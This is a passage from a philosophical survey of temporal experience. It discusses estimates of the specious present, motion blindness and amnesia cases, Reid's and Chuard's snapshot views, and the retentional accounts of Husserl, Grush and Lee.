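James took his figure of about a dozen seconds for the clearest part of the specious present from experiments with series of sounds. Wilhelm Wundt had found that listeners could grasp twelve beats as one group if the beats came between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds apart, a total of 3.6 to 6 seconds. Wundt's pupil Dietze found that they could identify as many as forty strokes without error if they heard them as five groups of eight or eight groups of five. At 0.3 seconds apart, forty strokes take twelve seconds. James chose this higher figure and added a vaguer fringe at each end.

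In *The Specious Present* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023), Barry Dainton objects that both experiments measured how accurately people could recall a series of sounds. When a twelve-second series ends, someone can recall its start without still perceiving it. Dainton suggests that James sometimes used "specious present" broadly, for everything that short-term memory and vivid anticipation make available. The clock example supports his doubt about the twelve-second figure, since if the specious present lasted that long, we should see the minute hand move, and we don't.

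Later estimates are shorter, but they differ by a factor of about ten. The German psychologist Ernst Pöppel proposed two to three seconds. People can accurately reproduce the length of a sound or a light up to about that duration, but do worse with longer ones. They hear some of a metronome's identical clicks as stressed, and group the clicks into units of up to about 2.5 seconds. An ambiguous drawing such as the duck-rabbit switches from one appearance to the other about every three seconds. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, reports that researchers have also cited the length of lines of poetry in different cultures. Among philosophers, Michael Lockwood suggested between one and one and a half seconds, Dainton half a second or less, and Galen Strawson about 0.3 seconds. The Austrian-Italian psychologist Vittorio Benussi tried to measure the longest change that people can take in as a whole,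 and arrived at 0.75 seconds.

Dainton suggests clapping three times, about a second apart, and asking yourself at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of the first. Most people will say no, but the answer depends on what "still aware" means. The relevant question is whether we hear one clap as following the other, and it is less obvious that a gap of a second prevents this. Nobody claims that we hear the first clap as simultaneous with the last, even when they are very close together.

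Hoerl argues that most of these measurements don't address the question philosophers introduced the specious present to answer, which is how we can perceive movement and change at all. The psychologists took that ability for granted and looked for patterns in what people perceive, such as how they group clicks or how often a drawing seems to reverse. Even if every experiment found the same two or three seconds, that would not show that a movement must fall within three seconds for us to see it. In his 2026 article, Hoerl grants that agreement between very different measures is some evidence of a common mechanism, but he thinks the idea is useful only to the extent that researchers can connect it with other work, such as work on temporal experience.

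His own proposal is to study the limit that the clock hands illustrate, the slowest movement that people can see. To calculate the length of the specious present from that limit, an experimenter also needs to know the smallest distance the viewer can detect, which may vary with time. Someone may be able to tell two positions apart when a hand moves between them quickly, but not when it takes a second longer. A movement could then be invisible either because it takes longer than one experience can cover or because the viewer loses track of the starting position within a single experience. The calculation from the table, which gave an upper limit of 1.7 seconds, assumed that the smallest detectable distance stays fixed, so it is only an illustration.

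The length may also change from one occasion to another. Lockwood suggested that the specious present shrinks in an emergency, so that fewer changes than usual fit into it and the world appears to slow down. The individuation argument would then imply that a frightened person should stop seeing some slow movements that she could see when calm. Phillips instead explains reports of this slowing by proposing that a frightened person's thoughts speed up while the perceived rate of events stays the same. On that view, there is no reason for slow movements to disappear.

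### Motion blindness

Some people lose the ability to see movement, a condition called motion blindness or akinetopsia. The best-documented case is L.M., a woman with damage to both sides of the back of her brain, whom Josef Zihl, Detlev von Cramon and Norbert Mai described in 1983. According to *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (2015), the neurobiologist Semir Zeki later remarked that the scientific world accepted this single case "without a murmur of dissent", although earlier reports of colour blindness from brain damage had met with some resistance.

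L.M. had trouble pouring tea, because the liquid looked frozen, like a glacier, and she could not see it rise in the cup. She could identify a car but could not judge its speed, so she could not cross the street. She usually left a room if more than two people were walking in it. She explained that "people were suddenly here or there but I have not seen them moving."

Zihl and his colleagues tested her sight, hearing and touch. She could not see movement towards or away from her. At the edges of her visual field she could only tell a moving target from a still one. In the centre she could see some movement, but reliably only at speeds up to about ten degrees of visual angle per second. She did not see the illusory movement that most people see when two lights flash one after the other in different places. Visual abilities that do not depend on movement were largely intact, and she could perceive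 movement normally by hearing and touch.

*Akinetopsia*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that other patients also tend to see moving objects as a series of still shots that jump from place to place, as if under a stroboscope. People walking downstairs, for example, seem to appear at lower and lower positions. *Life in stop motion*, another 2025 review, describes the opposite pattern in soldiers whom George Riddoch studied after gunshot wounds to the primary visual area of the brain. They could still consciously perceive motion but were otherwise blind.

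Most of the research on motion blindness has focused on a brain region called V5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that V5 cells seem to respond to the direction of movement, and that none respond to colour or shape. According to *Visual Neuropsychology in Development*, experimenters can cause motion blindness in healthy people by inhibiting V5 and, to a lesser extent, by inhibiting the primary visual area at the right moment. Motion vision thus depends on brain processes that can fail while a person still sees objects and their positions. This fits Broad's claim that seeing movement is more than seeing a thing in one place and remembering it in another, since L.M. could do both but could not normally see movement.

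### Short intervals without recall

James claimed that a creature without "reproductive memory", the ability to recall an event that has left consciousness, could still have a sense of time, but only of the few seconds just passing. People with severe amnesia come close to this condition, although they usually keep many memories from before their illness or injury.

The American patient Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. In 1973 Whitman Richards reported asking him to reproduce intervals of different lengths. Up to about twenty seconds, Molaison did about as well as people without amnesia. With longer intervals, his reproductions fell further and further short. From this trend, Richards estimated that an hour would be like three minutes to him.

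This supports James insofar as a person who cannot recall what happened ten minutes ago may still keep track of the last several seconds. But Molaison's short-term memory was largely intact, and he could have used it to reproduce the intervals. Twenty seconds is longer than even James's estimate of the clearest part of the specious present, and far longer than anyone else's. Accurate reproduction of a fifteen-second interval cannot show that he experienced its beginning and end together as present. If Dainton is right about the experiments of Wundt and Dietze, James's figure of a dozen seconds measured short-term memory, which this kind of amnesia spares, and that might explain why Molaison's limit was similar.

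Clive Wearing, an English musician whose memory for events lasts well under a minute after a brain infection in 1985, could still play the piano and conduct singers. His skilled performance alone cannot show that he heard one note follow another, since James's imagined speaker, aware only of the word being spoken, could perform well too. The better reason to think he did is that his illness destroyed his ability to recall events, and there is no particular reason to think that hearing a melody depends on that ability.

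Neither patient's case tests whether hearing succession requires primary memory. That test would need someone who had lost awareness of what was just past but could still hear the separate notes and report on them. Such a person would have great difficulty understanding the experimenter's question, since understanding a spoken sentence also takes time.

### The causal argument

Philosophers have used cases like L.M.'s in what Hoerl calls the causal argument. For a listener to hear D follow C, her hearing of C must affect her later experience in the right way. If something blocked that effect, she would hear C and then D without hearing D follow C. Motion blindness appears to be a real case of this failure in vision. Proponents of the argument usually add that the effect must be a feature of the later experience, so that the listener hears D differently because of C. That claim favours the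 retentional account, on which an experience of D can also represent C as just past.

Hoerl accepts that hearing succession depends on the right causal connections, but denies that this favours the retentional account. He says the argument so far describes failure only negatively, as a case in which the listener does not hear the succession. The individuation argument gives a positive description, that no single experience covers both notes. An extensional theorist can then say that hearing C makes the required difference by being part of the same longer experience as hearing D. If the connection fails, the experience that includes hearing C has ended and a new one has begun by the time D sounds. On this view, the causal connections determine how long one experience can last, and damage would shorten the specious present.

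He also questions whether the listener could have exactly the same experiences in both cases, with only the connection missing. With a specious present of normal length, she could hear three notes in isolation only if long silences separated them. Each experience would then contain one note and otherwise silence, whereas the experiences that make up her hearing of a quick C, D and E contain no such silences.

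L.M. is a poor illustration of a shortened specious present. A shorter specious present would make slow movements disappear first, because they need the most time to cover a visible distance, as the clock hands show. L.M. did better with slow movements than with fast ones. She may have worked out the slow ones from changes in position, in which case her results are weaker evidence of what she saw. But her hearing and touch were also unaffected, so her problem looks more like the loss of one visual ability than a general change in how much time her experiences covered. Motion blindness is therefore not a clear example of the failure that the causal argument describes, though this doesn't refute Hoerl's reply, since an extensional theorist can allow that vision of movement may fail for other reasons.

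V5's importance for seeing movement also does not settle how an experience of movement is arranged in time. Damage to V5 might prevent the brain from forming a momentary state that represents a movement, as a retentional theorist would expect, or it might interrupt a process that has to unfold along with the movement. In either case, the patient would say she had seen nothing move.

The patients' descriptions also do not support the view that normal experience is a series of stills to which a healthy brain adds movement. When L.M. said that the tea looked frozen, she was describing something that seemed to stay the same for a while, and an experience of something staying the same presents a stretch of time just as much as an experience of movement does. She also knew that the people in the room had been in one place before they were in another, but we cannot tell from her description whether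 she experienced that order or worked it out from memory, as we do with the hour hand.

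## The view that we only have a succession of experiences

James thought that we have a feeling of succession as well as successive feelings. Someone can accept his claim that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession, yet doubt that we ever have such a feeling. On this view, called the snapshot account, a listener who hears C and then D has two experiences, each presenting only its own note. She believes that she heard D follow C, but strictly she only had a succession of experiences. Defenders of the account don't have to explain how an experience can present a stretch of time, but they do have to explain why almost everyone thinks their own experiences do.

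### Reid's argument

Thomas Reid defended the account in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He held that the senses and consciousness reach only the present instant, and that nothing can come after anything else within an instant, so nobody can sense a succession. Since motion is a successive change of place, nobody can observe it by the senses alone, and memory has to supply the earlier places. Reid accepted "I see it move" as a loose, popular way of speaking, in which "the present" may mean the present hour, but he thought it false when taken strictly.

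Hoerl (2017), in *On the view that we cannot perceive movement and change*, reconstructs another route by which Reid reached this conclusion. Locke thought that we get the idea of succession by reflecting on the train of ideas in our own minds. Reid argued that if this reflection is a kind of inward perception, then perceiving that one idea follows another is just as hard to explain as perceiving that one note follows another. He concluded that the reflection must be memory, and his view is called the memory theory. Hoerl calls the theory that Reid rejected the mirroring theory, because it tries to explain our awareness of change by the fact that our ideas change in step with things. James dismissed much the same theory as too crude.

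Hoerl finds a tension between Reid's premise that our senses work only at the present instant and something Reid wrote soon afterwards. Reid argued that ideas with no duration, and no intervals between them, could never add up to any length of time, and that every part of a duration must itself last. If every part of an hour's listening lasts, it is unclear why our senses should work only at instants.

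### What memory can supply

On the simplest memory theory, hearing D follow C is hearing D while remembering C. Because the listener remembers C and no longer hears it, the notes do not sound together as a chord. But Phillips, drawing on Dainton, points out that a listener could hear a G while remembering a C and an E from days ago, and this would not be hearing a succession. Remembering the C and the E also would not settle which came first. An improved theory appeals to an automatic short-term memory that keeps the order. The listener hears C, then hears E while remembering C, then hears G while remembering C followed by E.

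Tye objected that this explanation assumes what it is supposed to explain. Someone who hears the notes *do*, *re*, *mi* can remember hearing *do* followed by *re* only if she did hear *do* followed by *re*, and that is the kind of experience the theory was meant to explain. Phillips answers that the theory has already explained it as hearing *do* and then hearing *re* while remembering *do*. When she hears *mi*, she remembers that experience. Each step relies only on the one before, and the series starts with a single note, so the explanation is not circular.

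Phillips thinks the simpler objection from the clock hands is the one that defeats the memory theory. It also applies to an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone finds a neighbour's dustbin in the middle of the road instead of on the pavement. She has a present perception and a memory, which is all the theory provides, yet she has only inferred that the dustbin moved.

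Requiring the memory to be recent and involuntary doesn't obviously help. Phillips imagines shutting one's eyes during a gory scene in a horror film and being unable to stop picturing what one has just seen, which is nothing like watching something move. A memory theorist could reply that the listener retains C as part of hearing D, as James's "primary memory" suggests. But then the experience of D presents more than D, and the theory has become a retentional account.

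So memory and present perception together do not explain how we perceive succession. Reid could accept this, since he denied that we perceive it. The philosopher Lorne Falkenstein has suggested that Reid still thought we are directly aware of succession, because he held that memory gives immediate knowledge of the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* reply that memory, for Reid, combines a conception with a belief. That sounds more like knowing that one note followed another than like hearing it follow. Either way, Reid's followers still have to explain why watching a friend wave seems so different from finding the dustbin in the road.

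### Chuard's defence

Philippe Chuard has offered the most developed modern explanation. In *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts* (2011), he used James's distinction to argue against the extensional account. Extensionalists usually say that an experience of succession differs from a mere succession of its parts. If so, it must have some feature that a mere succession lacks. Chuard argued that they have no credible candidate for this feature.

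Chuard's positive proposal, in a 2017 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how things seem to us by the features of a rapid series of static experiences, or snapshots. Suppose someone watches a friend wave. Each snapshot shows the arm in one place, with its colour and shape. The snapshots come in a certain order and at a certain rate, and the arm's place changes only slightly from one to the next. The viewer remembers some of the earlier snapshots and cannot detect the small gaps and jumps between them. According to Chuard, these features together account for everything we notice when we introspect. On his view, neither the snapshots nor any further experience presents the arm as moving.

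Chuard thinks we don't experience change, and he tries to explain why we seem to. He accepts this appearance but denies that it reveals how a stream of consciousness is structured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a quasi-realist in ethics, who denies that there are moral facts but tries to justify continuing to talk as if there were.

Chuard's claim that we cannot tell the difference from within rests largely on the limits of introspection. The viewer could discover that her experience was a series of snapshots only by noticing a gap, a jump or a motionless arm. The changes between neighbouring snapshots are too small for her to notice, and the gaps are too short. If Chuard is right, her confidence that she saw the arm move is no evidence against him, since she would be equally confident if she had only had the series of snapshots.

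It is less clear what her "seeming" to see movement is. If it is a belief she forms about her experience, Chuard has explained why people say that they see things move. But Broad thought that seeing movement was as distinctive as seeing red, and a belief does not have that kind of character. If the seeming is itself an experience that presents movement, then we do have such experiences. Chuard's best answer is that the character Broad noticed belongs to the whole series. A critic will then ask how a series of static experiences could have it. The five features are ingredients of an explanation, but Chuard does not quite show that they are enough.

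In *Experiential holism in time*, Chuard (2020) defends the claim that a longer experience just is a succession of short ones, whose properties and relations completely determine what the longer one is like. These relations include order, so hearing C and then D differs from hearing D and then C. He opposes holists such as Phillips, who think that a brief phase of experience owes some of its character to the longer experience it belongs to. Chuard argues that it is hard to make sense of this dependence in time. On the most natural reading, his worry is that what someone experiences now would depend on a whole that is not yet complete. He concludes that holism is either inconsistent or at odds with common assumptions about the mechanisms that produce experience.

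Others have asked whether the snapshots are experiences at all. In *Atomism and the Contents of Experience* (2014), Enrico Grube argues that the usual objections inspired by James fail, but whether the snapshot account is viable depends on how we define an experience. The account fails if a mental event counts as an experience only when it plays a certain role in the person's thinking, and is viable otherwise. In *Experiential parts* (2023), Chuard lists six definitions of "experience" and treats the choice between them as verbal. He says the parts of an experience need not be experiences, just as a table leg is not a table. This is reasonable as a point about parts, but it would be an awkward defence of the snapshot account, because if the snapshots are not experiences, the shortest experience may last long enough to be an experience of change.

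Hoerl mainly objects that the account is less intuitive than it looks. In 2011 Chuard had described a range of versions, from one in which vivid memories accompany each snapshot to one in which there are only successive snapshots. Hoerl thinks that these are Reid's two incompatible theories, and that neither explains the difference between how we experience the second hand and the hour hand of a clock. If memory explains our awareness of movement, we only ever know that either hand has moved. If the changing series explains it, we should see the hour hand move now and then, each time it reaches a visibly new place. Hoerl suggests that the account seems to fit common sense only because people slide from one theory to the other. Chuard's five features include both memories and gradual transitions, and he could say that the two hands differ in how quickly the transitions come. But most people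 think they notice a difference in kind, and this reply would make it a difference of degree.

In the abstract of a talk in *Temporal Projectivism & Temporal Transparency*, Chuard (2025) describes what he now calls the Lockean view, that we have successive snapshots of events, "and that is all". He grants that this view violates an important piece of common sense about experience.

### Five onlookers and a film

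Dainton uses five people beside a tennis court to illustrate what a single mind would be like if the snapshot account were true. A defender of the account can use Chuard's list to reply. The five people share no memories, and the ball may have crossed the court between one glimpse and the next, so the account does not imply that their glimpses would seem to anyone like watching a rally.

The case is more telling if one person has all five glimpses. She remembers the earlier ones, and she would probably say that the ball had moved, without claiming to have seen it move. But she would notice the darkness in between. If she blinked faster and faster until she could no longer notice it, the game would presumably look normal. The example does not decide between the snapshot theorist, who would describe this as a series of static glimpses whose gaps she can't detect, and Dainton, who would say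 that by then she was no longer having static glimpses.

Another possible reply is that five is too few, and that our snapshots form a true continuum, with infinitely many in any stretch of time. Dainton, following the French philosopher Henri Bergson, answers that packing separate experiences more closely doesn't join them. Even the points of a mathematical continuum are all distinct, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré described them as "exterior to one another". Chuard can agree, because his view requires only that the viewer can't tell that the experiences are separate.

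Some call the snapshot account the cinematic model because cinema seems to support it. However, a film's still pictures cause the audience's experiences and are not themselves experiences. At 20 to 30 pictures a second, the audience sees smooth apparent movement, and nobody sees the pictures as stills. A film therefore shows that static pictures can make people seem to see movement. The snapshot theorist needs static experiences to do this, and a film gives no reason to think that the audience has any. Some psychologists have proposed that perception itself comes in frames, but cinema is no evidence for this, and experiments on timing are needed to test it.

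### Snapshots that present motion

Robin Le Poidevin tentatively suggested a different defence in 2007. If someone stares at a waterfall and then looks at the bank beside it, part of the bank seems to flow upwards, yet it does not seem to get any higher relative to the rest of the bank. Le Poidevin inferred that the visual system may contain two mechanisms, one that registers "pure motion" without any change of place and another that keeps track of places with the help of short-term memory. A momentary experience could then seem dynamic because the pure-motion mechanism was active, even though the experience showed everything in one position. The case of L.M., who could tell where things were but usually could not see them move, fits this division well.

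Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, develops the idea into what he calls the dynamic snapshot theory. Philosophers often argue that motion takes time, so an experience whose content concerns only an instant cannot present motion. Prosser replies that a thing can be moving at an instant, though only because of where it is at other times. A car can be travelling west at fifty kilometres an hour at exactly noon. An experience could therefore have the content that the car is moving at a certain speed in a certain direction. The brain needs time to work this out, for example by comparing patterns on the retina, but the resulting experience need not present a stretch of time. Besides the waterfall illusion, Prosser cites experiments in which people see movement between two points too close together for them to tell apart.

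The theory does not cover James's case. If a clarinet slides up from C to D, the pitch has a rate of change at every moment that a vector can represent. When a pianist plays C and then D, the pitch changes with no measurable rate. Prosser's own example is a light that turns instantly from red to green. The light is not changing at any instant, so no snapshot can present the change.

For sudden changes, Prosser borrows a model from research on attention. The early visual system detects an abrupt difference in brightness or colour and draws attention to its location. Attention keeps the earlier state of that location in a brief memory store, and the brain compares it with the present state. The model explains why people can miss even large changes when the whole scene flickers, since the flicker sets off signals everywhere. Prosser suggests the viewer's experience has a content such as "a change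 has just occurred here". He admits this resembles the memory theory, though he thinks the comparison is more direct than recalling where an hour hand was.

McKenna (2021) objects that the illusory movement beside the waterfall still goes on for some time. To appear to flow without changing place, the bank has to appear to persist, so "temporality is inescapable". Shardlow (2019), in *Minima sensibilia*, argues against the theory on similar grounds. He argues that the illusion does not show that experiences of motion can occur without being extended in time, since the motion still seems like a process. Both objections succeed against using the illusion as evidence, because it separates motion from change of place but not from duration. Prosser could accept this, because he does not claim that anyone could experience motion at one instant without experiencing neighbouring times.

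Valtteri Arstila, who defends a similar theory, proposes separate mechanisms for the other kinds of temporal experience. McKenna thinks it simpler to suppose that whatever produces consciousness also produces all of them, which would explain why people go blind but never go "timeless". L.M.'s hearing and touch were spared, which suggests that vision has its own mechanism for perceiving movement, but nobody has shown that there is a similar mechanism for every other kind of change.

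Prosser himself ends by doubting that the snapshot, retentional and extensional accounts differ about sudden changes. On all three, information about C must survive in the brain until D arrives, or the listener could not report that D followed C. If the accounts agree about how the brain processes the notes, they predict the same reports, and we can't tell by introspection which is true. Chuard uses this sort of indistinguishability to defend the snapshot account. Prosser concludes that there may be no fact about which account is true, just as there may be no exact moment at which a large organisation such as the BBC receives a piece of news. He offers the agreement about processing only as a working hypothesis. If it is false, experiments could in principle rule out at least one of the three.

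## The view that one brief experience represents a whole succession

Reid and Chuard confine each experience to what is present, and so they give up the experience of succession. The retentional account keeps it by allowing one brief experience to represent the recent past as well as the present. Suppose a singer sings do, re, mi. When the listener hears re, her experience also represents do as having just sounded. This meets James's demand for more than a succession of feelings, because a single state represents both notes and their order. The listener does not hear a chord, because her experience does not represent the notes as sounding together.

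The account relies on the difference between representing two things at the same time and representing them as happening at the same time. A concert programme lists the overture and the finale on one page, but their positions show that one comes before the other. Defenders of the account have to explain what indicates order in an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the beginnings of an answer in Kant, who thought that representations of what we have just experienced accompany each momentary experience.

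### Brentano's attempt

The German philosopher Franz Brentano developed a theory of this kind in his lectures but never published it. His former student Edmund Husserl took it as the starting point for his own lectures at Göttingen in the winter of 1904–5. Martin Heidegger later edited these lectures, published as Husserl (1928), *Vorlesungen zur Phänomenologie des inneren Zeitbewußtseins* ("Lectures on the Phenomenology of Internal Time-Consciousness").

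Brentano asked what happens to a listener's experience of *do* when *re* begins. If it vanished without a trace, she would hear *re* by itself. If it stayed as it was, she would hear the two notes together, and by the end of a tune a jumble of all its notes. So something of the experience of *do* must remain in altered form. Brentano proposed that, by a law without exceptions, every perception immediately produces a memory-image of what we have just perceived. He called this "original association". The image is marked as past, and the mark changes as the tune goes on, so that *do* seems further and further back. Because he thought imagination supplied these images, Brentano concluded that, strictly speaking, we perceive only the note now sounding.

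Husserl objected that the image of *do* and the mark attached to it are both present while *re* sounds, so they do not explain how the listener can be aware of a note that is over. He also thought that if imagination supplies the earlier part of every tune we hear, it becomes hard to distinguish hearing a melody from imagining one. Hoerl points to evidence that by 1905 Brentano had changed his mind and begun to treat past and present as ways of being aware of something.

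### Husserl's three aspects and his diagram

Husserl thought the difference between past and present belonged here. When re sounds, the listener's experience has an aspect he came to call primal impression, in which she is aware of re as present. In another aspect, retention, she is aware of do as just past. In a third, protention, she is aware, perhaps only vaguely, of something still to come, such as mi. These are aspects of one experience, much as pitch and loudness are aspects of one sound. Protention would explain why she is startled if the singer stops after re.

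Husserl drew a diagram of how these aspects change as a tune goes on. A horizontal line stands for the passing moments. Suppose that *do* begins at the left-hand end, *re* half a second later and *mi* half a second after that.

At the start, the only note on the horizontal line is do. After half a second, re is on the line, and do has sunk along a slanting path to a point directly below re, at a depth of half a second. The vertical line from re through do shows everything the listener is aware of at that moment. After one second, mi is on the horizontal line, and the vertical line down from mi passes through re at a depth of half a second and do at a depth of one second.

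The horizontal line shows a succession of experiences, and each vertical line shows one experience of succession. The verticals serve the same purpose as the perpendiculars that James adapted from Ward. Husserl also uses slanting lines to show what happens to each note. The listener remains aware of the same *do*, in the same place in the tune, as it moves further into the past. Because the notes last, every point on the horizontal line has its own vertical, and the diagram has no gaps between experiences.

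Husserl also thought that the listener retains her earlier experiences as well as the notes. When mi sounds, she retains the experience she had when re was present, and that experience already contained a retention of do. She is therefore aware of do through a retention of a retention. He compared the result to a comet, with the present note as its head and the retentions as its tail.

### Neither an echo nor a recollection

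Retention, in the words of the Husserl scholar John Brough, "presents the absent in its absence". The philosopher Dan Zahavi, who quotes him, writes that the just-past tone does not linger in consciousness like a reverberation. If a weak do went on ringing in the listener's ears while the singer sang re, she would hear a chord with one quiet note, because an echo is a present sound, however faint. James's theory of fading brain processes escapes this objection only if the fading belongs to the brain's activity and not to what the listener hears.

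Hoerl (2013), in *Husserl, the Absolute Flow, and Temporal Experience*, describes one reading on which this point changed Husserl's whole view of perception. Husserl had earlier held that perceiving something involves present sensory material, which the mind interprets as an object. But when re sounds, the listener no longer senses do, and whatever she does sense then is present. Robert Sokolowski remarked that on the earlier view consciousness is "glutted with the present". On this reading, Husserl stopped looking for a sensory stand-in for do and treated retention and primal impression as basic ways of being aware. This avoids the implication that the listener hears the two notes together as a chord, but it leaves Husserl unable to explain why the retained do seems past, except by saying that to retain a note is to be aware of it as past.

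Recollection is different again. The listener can recall the tune tomorrow, go through it quickly or slowly, or start again from *re*. Husserl emphasised this freedom, which she lacks in retention because she cannot hurry *do* into the past or hold it back.

Husserl also held that an impression must come before every retention. Someone can seem to recall a nightingale she never heard, but on Husserl's view she cannot retain a note she never heard. Hoerl takes this dependence to be part of what retention is, rather than just a fact about its usual causes. On this reading, how the listener experiences things now depends on how she experienced them at other times, much as being a widow depends on having once had a spouse. This makes Husserl an unusual retentional theorist, and Phillips groups him with the extensionalists.

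### Vehicle and content

Modern versions of the account, such as those of Michael Tye, Rick Grush and Geoff Lee, rest on a distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, here a brain state, and the content is what it represents. The two need not share properties. Grush gives the example of a person whose brain is grey. This does not explain how she can see something grey, because her brain stays grey whatever she sees. Similarly, a brain state that lasts a twentieth of a second might represent a second of music.

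Husserl had noticed a related mismatch between experiences and what they present. If we look at a piece of chalk, close our eyes and open them again, we have two perceptions separated by a gap, but we see one piece of chalk that has been there throughout.

According to Hoerl, Grush disagrees with Husserl about what the experience represents, and Tye seems to as well. For Husserl, the listener is aware of do as past and re as present. Grush thinks she is aware only that do is earlier than re. When mi sounds, both do and re appear further from the present than before on Husserl's version. On Grush's version, do still appears earlier than re, and the experience adds mi as a later note.

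### Grush's model

Several researchers have tried to connect Husserl's three aspects with the workings of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science* describes the neuroscientist Francisco Varela's comparison of these aspects to the activity of assemblies of nerve cells, and models by Dan Lloyd and Grush. Grush's model, set out in *Internal models and the construction of time* (2005), has the clearest mechanism.

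Grush began from state estimation, a method that engineers use to track things from unreliable measurements. A program that follows an aircraft on radar repeatedly forecasts where the aircraft should be, compares the forecast with the next reading, and corrects its estimate. At any time it holds one estimate, of the aircraft's present state. That estimate changes as the aircraft moves, which he describes as letting time be its own representation. A brain that tracked a tune in this way would represent do, then re, then mi, but would never represent re as following do. James's objection to the theory he found "too crude" would apply to it.

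Grush argued that an internal model can instead estimate a trajectory, the course of events over a short interval. At each step, the model holds estimates of the recent past, the present and the near future. When a new signal arrives, the model corrects all of these estimates, including those of the past, and then the interval moves forward.

In a much simplified example, pitch is measured in semitones above do, so do is 0, re is 2 and mi is 4. The model assumes that each note will be two semitones higher than the last. It moves its estimate of the present note from its forecast halfway towards the signal from the ear. It then shifts its estimate of the previous note by the same amount, because under its assumption an error about one note suggests the same error about the note before. Suppose the signal for do is inaccurate, at 0.8 instead of 0.

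| Note sounding | Signal | Estimate of the note just past | Estimate of the present note | Forecast of the next note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do | 0.8 | none | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| re | 2.0 | 0.4 (do) | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| mi | 4.0 | 2.2 (re) | 4.2 | 6.2 |

When re sounds, its signal is 0.8 below the forecast. The model lowers its estimate of re from 2.8 to 2.4 and of do from 0.8 to 0.4, although do is over. The forecast in the last row is wrong, since the next note of the scale is fa, at 5. The model would correct it when fa sounded. A realistic version would take many steps within each note and would cover a fixed length of time.

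The row for re corresponds closely to one vertical in Husserl's diagram, with do as the retention, re as the primal impression and the forecast as the protention. The three numbers exist at the same time, and their order in the row represents the order of the notes. Grush's model differs from Husserl's in that it can revise its estimate of do after the note has sounded. Grush uses this to explain some illusions of touch, in which a later tap changes where an earlier one seemed to fall.

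The model shows that a physical system could hold a representation of a short succession at one time, and that this would be useful because later signals often help to interpret earlier ones. It doesn't show that anyone's experience consists in such a representation. A tracking program could hold the same numbers, and few people would say that the program experiences a succession.

### Lee's atoms

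Geoff Lee, who defends the retentional account, argues in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014) that experiences of time are atoms, with no internal structure that matches the order of the events they present. In *Consciousness and the Passage of Time*, he describes his view as similar in some ways to Husserl's. His main argument for it, the trace-integration argument, relies on how the brain stores recent information. Gerardo Viera quotes the argument in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* (2019).

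Suppose the listener says, "Re came after do." By the time re reaches her brain, its first response to do has ended. A past event can affect what she says now only through something it left behind. Her brain must therefore contain a trace of do and combine it with its response to re. Lee calls this combining trace integration, and he thinks that information about time must go through this process before we can use it in speech, reasoning or deliberate action.

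He then assumes that we can normally use what we experience in these ways, unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. He infers that the state underlying the listener's experience of the succession is the output of trace integration. That output represents do and re over the same short period. If an experience occurs at the same time as its underlying brain state, then the parts of her experience that concern do and re occur together. So her experience is an atom, without an earlier part for do and a later part for re.

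Following the neuroscientists Michael Mauk and Dean Buonomano, Lee suggests that the brain turns patterns in time into patterns in space. The note re would make different cells fire, or make the same cells fire at different rates, depending on whether do or silence came before it.

Lee's argument is stronger than an appeal to intuitions about the principle of simultaneous awareness, because anyone who thinks that the brain produces speech has to accept that *do* leaves a trace. Viera accepts this but denies that Lee's conclusion follows. In his example, a tone lasts 80 milliseconds. When it ends, the listener's brain must contain a state that lets her report the whole duration. But earlier stages of the process that produced this state may have represented the tone as lasting 50, 60 and then 70 milliseconds. If those stages are parts of her experience, its parts come in the same order as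 the parts of the tone, and the experience isn't an atom, even though the brain integrates traces throughout.

Some psychologists have proposed a mechanism that would fit this description, in which a pacemaker in the brain gives out regular pulses and a counter adds them up. The count at each stage represents the time elapsed so far. Critics reply that nobody has found such a clock after years of searching. Viera needs only some process with stages of this kind, and he thinks research on short durations supports one.

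Lee could answer that the earlier stages cause the experience without being parts of it, just as mixing the dough is not part of the loaf. Viera's objection doesn't refute this reply, but it shows that Lee needs a further reason to count only the final state as the experience. The information the listener can use doesn't settle what she experiences, because hearing do and then re might be an extended process that leaves a compact trace, and she might consult that trace when she reports what she heard.

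Viera also doubts that a single account fits every experience of time. Haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, makes people worse at comparing durations, both when these are around a twentieth of a second and when they are around a second. Midazolam, a sedative, has this effect only for the longer durations. If different mechanisms deal with different intervals, and others with order or rhythm, some may unfold in step with what they represent while others do not. Viera concludes that the retentional and extensional accounts are both false as general theories. This follows only if the experiences have the same structure as the mechanisms. Lee makes the same assumption about the output of trace integration.

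### Can a brief state present a longer time?

Hearing do, re and mi as a succession seems to take as long as the notes do. A defender of the retentional account has to explain how a state that doesn't seem to last could present something that seems to last.

Viera imagines that Susan has to keep track of two events she cannot observe. One device plays a tone for each event, in the same order and with the same gap. Another shows two lights, one whose colour indicates which event came first and one whose shade indicates how long the gap was. Susan can learn the same facts from either device, and nobody could tell from her behaviour which one she was using. Like the lights, a petrol gauge doesn't need to have the property it indicates, since it can show that a tank is full without being full itself. If a brain state gets its content from what it reliably indicates, then it can represent a tune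 without unfolding like one.

The gauge theory also helps explain something James left open, which is why a strong brain process and a weak one should give the experience of a succession and not of a loud note and a soft one together. On this theory, the weak process represents *do* as earlier because that sort of brain activity normally occurs when *do* sounded a moment ago. A real chord would normally produce some other pattern.

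But Susan works out the order of the events from the lights, as we work out that an hour hand has moved, and does not hear it. The example shows that a state can carry information about order without having that order itself, but leaves open whether such a state could amount to hearing re follow do. Defenders of the account need to add that hearing the order consists only in having a state that carries this information in the right place in the mind. Many philosophers accept this kind of theory for experience in general, but someone who thinks that an experience of sound must itself fill time will see no reason to accept it here.

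### Why the notes seem to go by

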